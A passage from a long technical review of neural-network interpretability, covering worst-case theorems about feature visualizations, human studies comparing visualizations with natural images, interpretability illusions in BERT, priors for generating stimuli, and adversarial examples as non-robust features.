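| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No |
| It only curves upwards (convex) | No | No |
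| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps a little, cutting the error that a decoder can't rule out from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on the slope can help more. If a researcher knows that a unit's slope in the dog example never exceeds 1.2, the activation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 at x = 0.5, and between 0.1 and 0.3 at x = 0.25, which is closer to the minimum. The guarantee disappears once the limit reaches twice the average slope between the two extremes. Both units in the example are that steep where they climb, with a slope of 2. Few researchers will know of a limit below that threshold for a real unit. The adversarial examples that Melamed and colleagues studied, where a small change to the input flips a network's answer, suggest that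 ordinary networks are often steep.

The failure for affine units is more surprising, because these are just weighted sums. Suppose x₁ measures stripes and x₂ measures blur, each from 0 to 1. One unit computes 0.95·x₁ + 0.05·(1 − x₂), so it responds almost entirely to stripes. Another computes 0.05·x₁ + 0.95·(1 − x₂), so it responds almost entirely to sharpness. Both reach their maximum of 1 for sharp stripes and their minimum of 0 for a blurred image without stripes. For blurred stripes, the first gives 0.95 and the second 0.05. This pair is a slight variation on the one Geirhos and colleagues use in their proof. The example also limits the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation isolates causes. Both features are causes here, but the optimiser pushes each one to its limit however small its weight, so the resulting image doesn't show which one affects the unit more.

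This failure depends on the separate limits for each input. Geirhos and colleagues note that without them, the best input for an affine unit would be proportional to its weights, and that a regulariser might have a similar benefit. The fur detector described earlier is an example, since its optimised input was limited only in total length.

### How far a worst-case argument reaches

The theorems show that for every unit, there is another possible unit with the same visualization and different behaviour, but not that training ever produces it. Networks trained on photographs may nearly always contain units whose behaviour falls off from the peak in a way that people guess correctly. The table's third row doesn't rule this out, because it allows any training data, and the proof constructs data to fit each of the two functions. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the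 worst case. They think the counterexamples are simple enough that training could plausibly produce them, but that finding out how often it does would require a much better theory of what networks learn. They leave this as an open problem.

They did show that someone can deliberately make a network's visualizations misleading. They altered GoogLeNet so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This matters to an auditor who doesn't trust a network's developer, but it is weak evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with.

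The error measure is also strict, because a decoder fails if it is badly wrong about a single image, even one of pure static. But the argument can also work with average error. Suppose f₁ stays near 0 until just before x = 1, and f₂ rises to nearly 1 just after x = 0. The two units then differ by almost 1 on nearly every input, so no decoder could have a low average error for both.

The theorems also apply to natural inputs, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone who prefers such inputs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest-scoring examples and still differ close to those examples. The theorems are therefore a reason not to rely on extremes, whether generated or natural. The case for photographs over visualizations has to come from evidence about what people can predict with each.

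### What people can predict from each kind of picture

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on channels of GoogLeNet, using the visualization method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The researchers took the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range to make the task as easy as possible. The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were visualizations and 92% when they were photographs. With photographs, they also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50%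 expected from guessing.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 91% with photographs against 72% with visualizations. Participants still did better with photographs, by 73% to 64%, when they saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with especially clear visualizations made no significant difference.

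One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to account for how units respond to natural inputs. That is a good answer if the aim is to rank photographs, but the task can't test whether visualizations are better at isolating causes. A participant who mistakes the stripe detector described earlier for a ball detector may still answer correctly by choosing the new photograph with a ball in it.

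Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to get around this. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a square patch in each. They placed the patch in one copy to make the activation as low as possible, and in the other to make it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a channel responds to the stripes and not to the ball should do better than someone who confuses the two.

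Crowd workers were right 67% of the time with visualizations and 60% of the time with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave between 66% and 67%. A simple rule that uses no reference images, choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, scored 63%. So neither visualizations nor photographs had a detectable advantage over the other, even though the task was designed around the supposed strength of visualizations. This is good evidence against a large advantage for visualizations, but the task may be too insensitive to detect a small difference. Two of the researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, and a large square can hide both a cause and whatever usually appears with it.

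Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the original task on a larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% in all nine, and larger or more recent networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Visualizations were less helpful than photographs in every network tested with both. Vision transformers were tested only with photographs because there was no accepted method of making visualizations for them. Visualizations were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but still far less helpful than photographs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the human participants with an automatic measure of image similarity and, partly because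 of such results, uses only photographs as reference images.

For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder by keeping the same reference images but using less extreme photographs as the choices. They first took the more activating photograph from the 99th percentile, where only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with visualizations. With photographs, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. They didn't test visualizations at those levels.

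Some decline is unsurprising, since the activations people must tell apart are closer together. The drop is still strikingly large, because a photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than almost all others. The researchers also checked whether the strongest activations form a separate group, which could mean that the unit responds to something different at its peak. They found a single distribution that tapers off smoothly. In real networks, and with both kinds of picture, people who can recognise what a unit does at its peak have trouble predicting what it does a little below it, which is the problem that f₁ and f₂ illustrate.

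A control experiment shows that scores in the easy version are also somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two networks but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored about 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does *not* respond to. Measured against these baselines instead of 50%, the transformer's units rank as easier to interpret than ResNet-50's, which reverses the earlier order. This kind of elimination probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over visualizations, because Borowski and colleagues found that advantage even when participants saw only a single strongly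 activating image.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants saw a visualization, nine photographs and maps of where a feature was active, and then either clicked where the feature would be active in a new photograph or described it in words. Everyone saw both the visualization and the photographs, so the study can't show which helped more. It does show that participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. Of the six networks, they were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that network.

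Visualizations help people beat chance, which may seem to contradict Theorem 2. Geirhos and colleagues answer that people's way of reading the pictures can happen to suit a particular unit, but that people can't tell from the pictures whether it does. They also tested whether people do better with simpler units, as the theorems would suggest. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started the optimiser from a photograph and measured how sharply its direction turned between the first steps. People scored higher on units with less turning (a rank correlation of −0.36). But their scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how far the whole path departed from a straight line, so the evidence is weak. Geirhos and colleagues separately tested another possible explanation for the weaker results with visualizations, which is that networks process them differently from photographs.

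### When natural examples mislead

Most of the natural examples in these experiments are also extremes, and extremes can mislead even when they are all real. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this while trying to interpret BERT, a language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and recorded the final layer's activations for each.

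The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and named the neuron after it.

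To see how common this is, two judges looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both judges also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space. If random directions are as likely as neurons to have top sentences that share a theme, a shared theme is poor evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

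Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple classifier can tell from a sentence's activations which collection it came from. The farthest point along a given direction therefore falls among different sentences in each collection. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so ten sentences from the same edge will usually share a topic, whatever the direction represents. The judges may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported nearly three times as many per set as another.

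In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion remained with these outliers removed, and even with the farthest 10% removed. The full analysis covers only one layer of one fairly old model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. Still, it shows that natural datasets differ, and that moving from Quora to Wikipedia can completely change a neuron's apparent meaning.

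### Sampling the whole range, from several sources

The usual reply is to keep natural inputs but stop relying on the top few from one source. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, sorted the sentences in each collection by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Within single collections, 23% to 30% of pairs had one. Only 1.9% had a steady trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce across all four. Some directions therefore have a meaning that holds across sources. However, this meaning mostly concerns common words such as "can" and "is", and a list of ten top sentences would probably not reveal it.

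Researchers are making the same change in how they score written descriptions of neurons. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and count how many fit the description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects that this method ignores weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

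Suppose 1,000 photographs include 400 of animals, 100 of them dogs, and a neuron is active only for the dogs. The descriptions "animals" and "dogs" both fit every top photograph, so both get a perfect score. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. On this measure "dogs" scores 1 and "animals" about 0.41, because the neuron is inactive for the 300 photographs of other animals.

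Different parts of a neuron's activation range may also need different descriptions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares removing a concept from a language model by setting a neuron to zero whenever it is active with doing so only when its activation falls within a narrow band. Using the narrow band did less damage to the model's general abilities. This fits the idea that a neuron has different functions at different activation levels, but any method that changes fewer activations should provide some of the same benefit.

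Wider sampling can show that a pattern holds only in one dataset or only at the highest activations, but it can't separate features that almost always occur together, such as boats and water. Telling a boat detector from a water detector requires pictures of boats on land, and if there aren't enough of these, researchers have to make them.

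## The case for keeping generated stimuli close to natural data

An optimiser with full control of the pixels can produce images missing from a photograph collection, but it may also add patterns that no photograph contains. A middle position is that generated stimuli are sound as long as something keeps them close to natural data. In the fur example, this would mean searching only among images where the pixel pattern x2 is 0. The search would then return a furry image, and the unit's leftover weight of 3 on x2 would have no effect.

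Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as

x* = arg max f(x) − λR(x)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is larger for less natural images, and λ sets the weight of R. Nobody has a formula for naturalness, so every method needs a substitute for R. The random shifts and frequency scaling in the 2017 recipe are fairly weak substitutes. Researchers have also tried three stronger substitutes: taking the images from a generator network, holding the image's spectrum fixed, and matching the activations that photographs produce.

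### Searching among a generator's images

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image resembling an ImageNet photograph. Instead of searching over pixels, they searched over codes:

y* = arg max f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs from the unit back through the image to the code. The method updates only the code and keeps each of its entries within a range typical of photographs. The resulting pictures look much more realistic than earlier ones, with whole objects and plausible colours.

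Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the method for realism. They tried random settings for λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was. The pictures also got worse for networks whose design differed more from CaffeNet, the classifier whose activations the generator had learned to turn back into images. If one network's pictures are blurrier than another's, the reason may therefore be that the generator suits that network less well, though Nguyen and colleagues note that gradients may also travel less well through deeper networks.

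Newer versions use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, applied one to macaque area V4. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the current image. They adjust this prediction using a second network, f, which predicts a neuron's response:

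ε′ = ε − λ∇f(x̂)

Subtracting the adjusted noise moves the image towards a stronger predicted response. The gradient uses x̂, an estimate of the finished image, because f was trained only on clean images. Raising λ increases the predicted response but makes the image less natural.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested whether the images also produce high activations in models they weren't made for, using two designs of response-predicting network. One assumes that a neuron always responds to the same part of the image, while the other lets that location shift. Images made for the first design gave an average activation of 6.53 in the second, compared with 5.51 for images from ordinary gradient ascent. In the other direction, the averages were 5.50 and 4.42, and both differences were significant. The middle position predicts this, since two models trained on the same neurons' responses should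 agree best on images similar to their training images.

The transfer was far from complete. Images from a separately trained copy of the same design gave averages of 10.56 for the second design and 11.76 for the first. These averages are also network predictions, and Ren and Bashivan's results on V4 are a reason not to assume that the neurons would respond as predicted.

### Fixing the spectrum

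Fel and colleagues avoid a learned generator because its contribution is hard to distinguish from that of the network under study. Their method, MACO, represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude r (its strength) and a phase φ (its position). It fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

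F⁻¹ turns the waves into pixels, τ is a random crop with added noise, and E is the average over these changes. The magnitudes are fixed because the 2017 recipe, applied to a vision transformer, produced images with much more energy in fine patterns than photographs have. Fixing them prevents this excess. It should do little harm to recognisable content, because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

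Requiring an image to have natural Fourier magnitudes restricts it much less than using a generator does. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases meets the requirement perfectly but looks something like cloudy noise. Any boats or birds in the picture must therefore come from the network under study, but the network may also combine ordinary waves in unnatural ways.

Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of the MACO images made for a vision transformer, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 recipe. In a study with 174 participants, based on Zimmermann and colleagues' covered-patch task, people did better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 recipe, which gave no significant advantage over having no images.

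When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and noise, along with a mask that hides unimportant areas, the class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. They acknowledge that a visualization may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a misleading feature that the network uses.

### Matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations in the layers before the target unit are distributed like those of real photographs, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. For an output unit, the reference images are 50 random training images of its class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

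The matching works on one channel at a time:

1. Run each reference photograph through the network, sort the channel's activations across positions from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
2. Run the generated image through the network and rank its own activations in that channel.
3. Give each position a target, which is the entry with the same rank in the averaged list.
4. Take the mean squared difference between activations and targets, add it up over channels and layers, and change the pixels to reduce the total. Small penalties on pixel noise and image size in the mathematical sense (the length of the pixel vector) are added to this loss.

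Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged list is (0, 0, 1, 2.5). If the generated image gives (5, 1, 4, 0), the targets are (2.5, 0, 1, 0) and the loss is (6.25 + 1 + 9 + 0)/4, or about 4.1. The loss permits one strong response but penalizes two very strong ones. This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks seen in many feature visualizations, because repetition produces more high activations than a photograph would.

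Sorting discards position, so the loss doesn't specify where the strong response should be. This probably contributes to VITAL's failures. Görgün and colleagues report that the method has trouble with complex arrangements such as ambulances, and that it generated a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, which they attribute to the matching loss.

Matching activations alone would also copy the background. If a unit detects ears and most of its reference patches include grass, the earlier layers will respond to the grass too. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit to estimate how much each earlier unit contributed to its activation. Activations caused by grass that contribute nothing to the ear unit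 get scores near zero, so they have little effect on the loss.

The table gives the main results for ResNet50. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with captions. The last column is an AUROC, the chance that a generated image activates an inner unit more strongly than a photograph drawn from the 50 that activate it most. DeepInversion, an earlier method that maximises the class score while using feature statistics, doesn't produce images for inner units.

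| Images | Class recognised by ResNet50 | Class recognised by CLIP | AUROC against top photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| 2017 recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 0.31 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 0.26 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 0.56 |

VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognise, but parts of the comparison are puzzling. The 2017 recipe is designed to maximise activation, yet its images usually activated inner units less than the top photographs did. The optimiser evidently hadn't come close to the maximum, so better settings might narrow the gap with VITAL. MACO also did much better in Fel and colleagues' own tests, where other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images it made for a related network, ResNetV2.

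In a study with 58 participants, people's free descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct class than their descriptions of images from MACO or DeepInversion. Another 42 people did a covered-patch task for nine inner units and were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 recipe. Neither study included a group that saw only photographs, which is an important omission because VITAL needs 50 reference photographs for every unit, and a researcher could show people those instead. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs helped people more than older visualizations did.

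VITAL has a further weakness for output units, because its basic loss doesn't include the unit being explained. It matches earlier layers to photographs chosen by class label. Two networks with identical earlier layers but different final weights would therefore get the same picture, even if one relied on a mushroom's cap and the other on the forest floor. Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance scores for output units. The picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, then kept only the cap and its colour. They describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy for people to interpret and making it faithful to the network's reasoning. The table's results for output units come from the version without relevance scores.

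The reference photographs strongly affect the result. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of the pictures. The target network's recognition rate is therefore a poor check on the references. Grouping the reference patches first can also help separate concepts. For one channel, the MACO image produced strong activation but mixed a burrito with a dog's body, and Görgün and colleagues used grouping to produce a separate picture of each.

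VITAL doesn't maximise a unit's activation, so it avoids judging the unit by its most extreme input. But it also loses much of what Olah and colleagues wanted from optimisation, which was to distinguish what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause in a dataset. If every reference photograph of a boat contains water, the basic version will reproduce the water. The relevance scores can remove the water only if they correctly identify what the unit uses.

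### Text that activates a unit and still reads like text

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, so an optimiser can't change it by a small amount as it can a pixel. It can also maximise a unit with gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, address both problems. For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximise

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ [−log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)]

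The first term is the activation. The second penalises improbable text using the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the ones before it. When λ = 0, only the activation counts. A large λ favours text to which the language model gives high probability.

The best value of λ, the weight on fluency, differs between units, so the method runs eight searches together, with values from 0.1 to 10. Each search starts from 12 random tokens. At each step, the method uses gradients to pick 512 promising replacements for every position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token, and keeps the best variant for each λ. After 300 steps, the result is a list of prompts ranging from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high ones.

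Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Ordinary 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A prompt ending in "so for example" had a cross-entropy of 3.48 and an activation of 7.34. The strongest prompt had an activation of 10.16 but a cross-entropy of 8.16. At a cross-entropy of about 4, their search for prompts found activations 1 to 1.5 units above the best examples in 500 million tokens of training text. It also found that the misspelling "exmaple" activates the neuron, which a dataset search could easily miss.

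Optimised prompts don't always beat real text. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that align the model's activations with random directions. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, they found slightly better alignments by scanning 100 million tokens of real text than by optimising. This suggests that when prompts have to be plausible, real text may already contain examples that are just as good.

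Low cross-entropy also doesn't guarantee that a person would write the text. The prompt "Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if" passes easily, at 3.49. Pythia-12B scored the fluency of prompts made to activate its own neurons, so the penalty kept them close to text to which that model assigns high probability. The "example" neuron also responds to many unrelated prompts at activations below 5, so fluent prompts that activate it near its peak show only part of its behaviour.

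*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method in two ways. In the first, a language model periodically rewrites the candidate prompts, and the gradient search resumes from the rewritten versions. In the second, the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and a second model fills in the rest. Both gave a better trade-off between activation and fluency than the original method. The second also makes it easier to tell which tokens the unit responded to, because these are the frozen tokens that contribute most, while the filled-in words come mostly from the second model.

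People's fluency ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy on a subset of the texts (a correlation of 0.94), but optimisers can still produce odd solutions. One task was to edit a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The original method produced a nonsensical sentence mentioning shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. Graham and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can be informative, because they can reveal that a feature responds to particular words and not to their meaning.

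### Whether the content comes from the unit or the prior

All these methods add a prior, a built-in preference for some inputs over others. The main objection is that a strong prior can supply the recognisable content by itself. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image made to activate the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But their generator learned from photographs, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so the grass may come from the generator's prior instead.

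Suppose a classifier's unit responds only to the mower, and raising one entry of the generator's code by 1 adds 1 to the amount of mower in the image and 0.8 to the amount of grass. The step raises the unit's activation by 1, so the optimiser takes it, even though the grass contributes nothing. This is the baseball problem again. An unconstrained optimiser would leave out the grass, but a generator that has learned to draw the two together adds it.

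Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator makes every picture look normal. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The photographs were altered by shuffling their quarters for one network, swapping their colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. The same generator produced mostly coherent pictures for the ordinary classes' units and shuffled, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes' units. This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force normal layout, colour or sharpness on every picture. It doesn't settle whether a background such as grass comes from the unit or from the generator, because the altered classes presumably kept their usual combinations of objects and backgrounds.

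A more informative control is to keep the same unit and change the image generator's prior. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this for macaque neurons with one generator that tends to produce textures and another, BigGAN, that produces lifelike objects. For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the first generator arrived at a brown curved surface and BigGAN at a bird on grass. The two pictures produced about the same firing rate. A researcher with only BigGAN might have called this site a bird detector, but the pictures shared a curved edge, which appeared in the bird's neck.

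Across 154 pairs of searches, the two final images for the same site were more alike than images for different sites, with average similarities of 0.414 and 0.397 on a measure from an artificial network. The difference is statistically significant but small, which suggests that most of what the measure captures doesn't depend on the site. When Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted the firing, maps for the same site also agreed more than maps for different sites. This supports their view that the neurons respond to local features rather than whole objects.

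Another control is to change part of the stimulus and measure the activation again. If replacing the grass with gravel makes no difference, the unit probably didn't need the grass. Thompson and colleagues do something similar for text, replacing each token with 32 alternatives and recording how far the activation falls. Replacing words that the fluency penalty added for grammar should make little difference.

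Researchers can also test the resulting description on natural inputs. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched for inputs to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that produce pictures on which two classifiers disagree. The pictures suggested that a classifier based on CLIP labels plain waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They then retrieved real images of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables, and the classifier made the same mistakes with high confidence. It had also labeled generated pictures of a bar in space as "space bar", and its confidence in that label on two real images was 0.81 and 0.40. Real images can confirm that an error isn't limited to generated pictures, though they can't show that every detail of a generated picture mattered.

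*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a way to check a verbal description of a monkey neuron by generating images from it and comparing the neuron's predicted responses to them with its predicted responses to random natural images. The natural images go through the same rotations and other changes of position, so those changes can't explain a difference in response. The difference could still arise because only one set of images is generated, and ruling that out would require generated images of unrelated subjects. Such an effect may exist. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that hidden neurons in two image classifiers respond significantly less to Stable Diffusion's images than to the real photographs paired with them.

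The two contributions may become harder to separate as methods combine them more closely. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses activations from brain regions or network units to shape the generator's codes, so changing a code can produce a realistic preferred image without a separate search for each picture. The paper reports stronger effects on activation and greater realism than a recent alternative, but neither result shows which details the unit requires.

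A prior can also exclude the images a unit responds to most. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, searches with the texture generator significantly raised firing at all ten sites in the primary visual cortex, while searches with the more lifelike BigGAN did so at none. In the artificial networks they tested, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer, including the one that classifies objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) avoids this restriction by optimising images for small regions of the human brain without a generator, so the search can settle on patterns that no photograph contains.

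## The case that responses to unnatural inputs are part of what the network has learned

An unrecognisable visualization may be accurate, because the network may work in a way that people don't recognise. Methods that keep generated images close to photographs are meant to correct such visualizations as errors. But a unit's strong response to apparent noise comes from the same weights that process photographs, so a definition that leaves out that response is incomplete.

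Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these changes alter patterns that distinguish one class from another in ordinary photographs. Researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

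### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

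E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful on ordinary images but loses or reverses its correlation under attack.

Suppose y is 1 for photographs of dogs and −1 for photographs of cats. Let x1 be 1 for a dog-like body shape and −1 for a cat-like one, and suppose it matches y in 90% of photographs. Let x2 measure a faint pixel pattern, and suppose it is 0.1 in every dog photograph and −0.1 in every cat photograph. After rescaling the pattern to 10·x2, the correlation with y is 0.8 for shape and 1 for the pattern. An attacker who can change x1 or x2 by 0.2 can lower the correlation to 0.6 for shape and −1 for the pattern.

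Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage use of the pattern. The rule x1 + 20·x2, where a positive score means "dog", classifies every photograph correctly, because the pattern contributes 2 towards the correct answer and shape contributes at most 1 against it. An optimiser searching for the input of length 1 with the highest score would return about (0.05, 1.00), which is nearly all pattern. The picture would look like noise, but it would correctly show which feature most affects the classifier's score on photographs.

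The fur detector described earlier would also produce a picture dominated by a pattern that looks meaningless, but its pattern never occurs in photographs. Nobody could tell these two cases apart by looking at the pictures, so a researcher would have to check whether the pattern varies among natural images and predicts anything about them.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such patterns in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and in a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects. They began with an adversarially trained network, whose weights θ minimise the loss L on the worst small change to each training image:

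min over θ of E[max L(x + δ, y)], where the change δ has length at most ε

Ilyas and colleagues used the robust network to build a "robust" dataset. For each training photograph x, they picked another at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of x. They gave the result x's label. Features that the robust network doesn't use should stay as they were in the random starting photograph, so they don't predict the label. They built a "non-robust" dataset the same way from an ordinary network. Its images mostly still look like their starting photographs, so the labels seem wrong to a person.

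They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs:

| Training method and data | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.25 | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
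| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability to attack depends on the data as well as on the training method.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made an adversarial change to each photograph so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. A slightly altered photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The changes had a length of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet. When the targets were chosen at random, networks trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% of those from restricted ImageNet. When all photographs in a class had the same wrong target,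 accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet.

In the dog and cat example, attacking a dog photograph changes its pattern from 0.1 to −0.1 but leaves its shape alone, and the image is then labeled "cat". In the new training set, the pattern always agrees with the label, while shape disagrees with it 90% of the time. A network might therefore learn the rule −x1 + 20·x2, where x1 is shape and x2 is pattern. An ordinary photograph of a dog with a dog-like shape then scores −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct. If the network relied more on reversed shape, with the rule −3·x1 + 20·x2, the same photograph would score −1 and the network would classify it as a cat. With random targets, shape is unrelated to the new labels, so training does little to make the network use shape in reverse. This is consistent with the higher accuracy with random targets.

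If the attacks had used only patterns that never occur in photographs, the new networks would have learned nothing useful about ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues got a result like this in a control experiment, where they made the fixed-target images by attacking a robust network instead of an ordinary one. A network trained on these images classified only 5.8% of test photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% to the wrong class that had been paired with their true class in training. It had evidently learned the labels from the visible objects.

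An attack can move an image a short way along a direction in which real photographs differ, so "adversarial" doesn't mean the same thing as "off-manifold". A forum post, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, says a pattern people don't notice is "fair game" for telling classes apart, because no rule gives priority to the features people notice.

### Attacks that use nothing in the data

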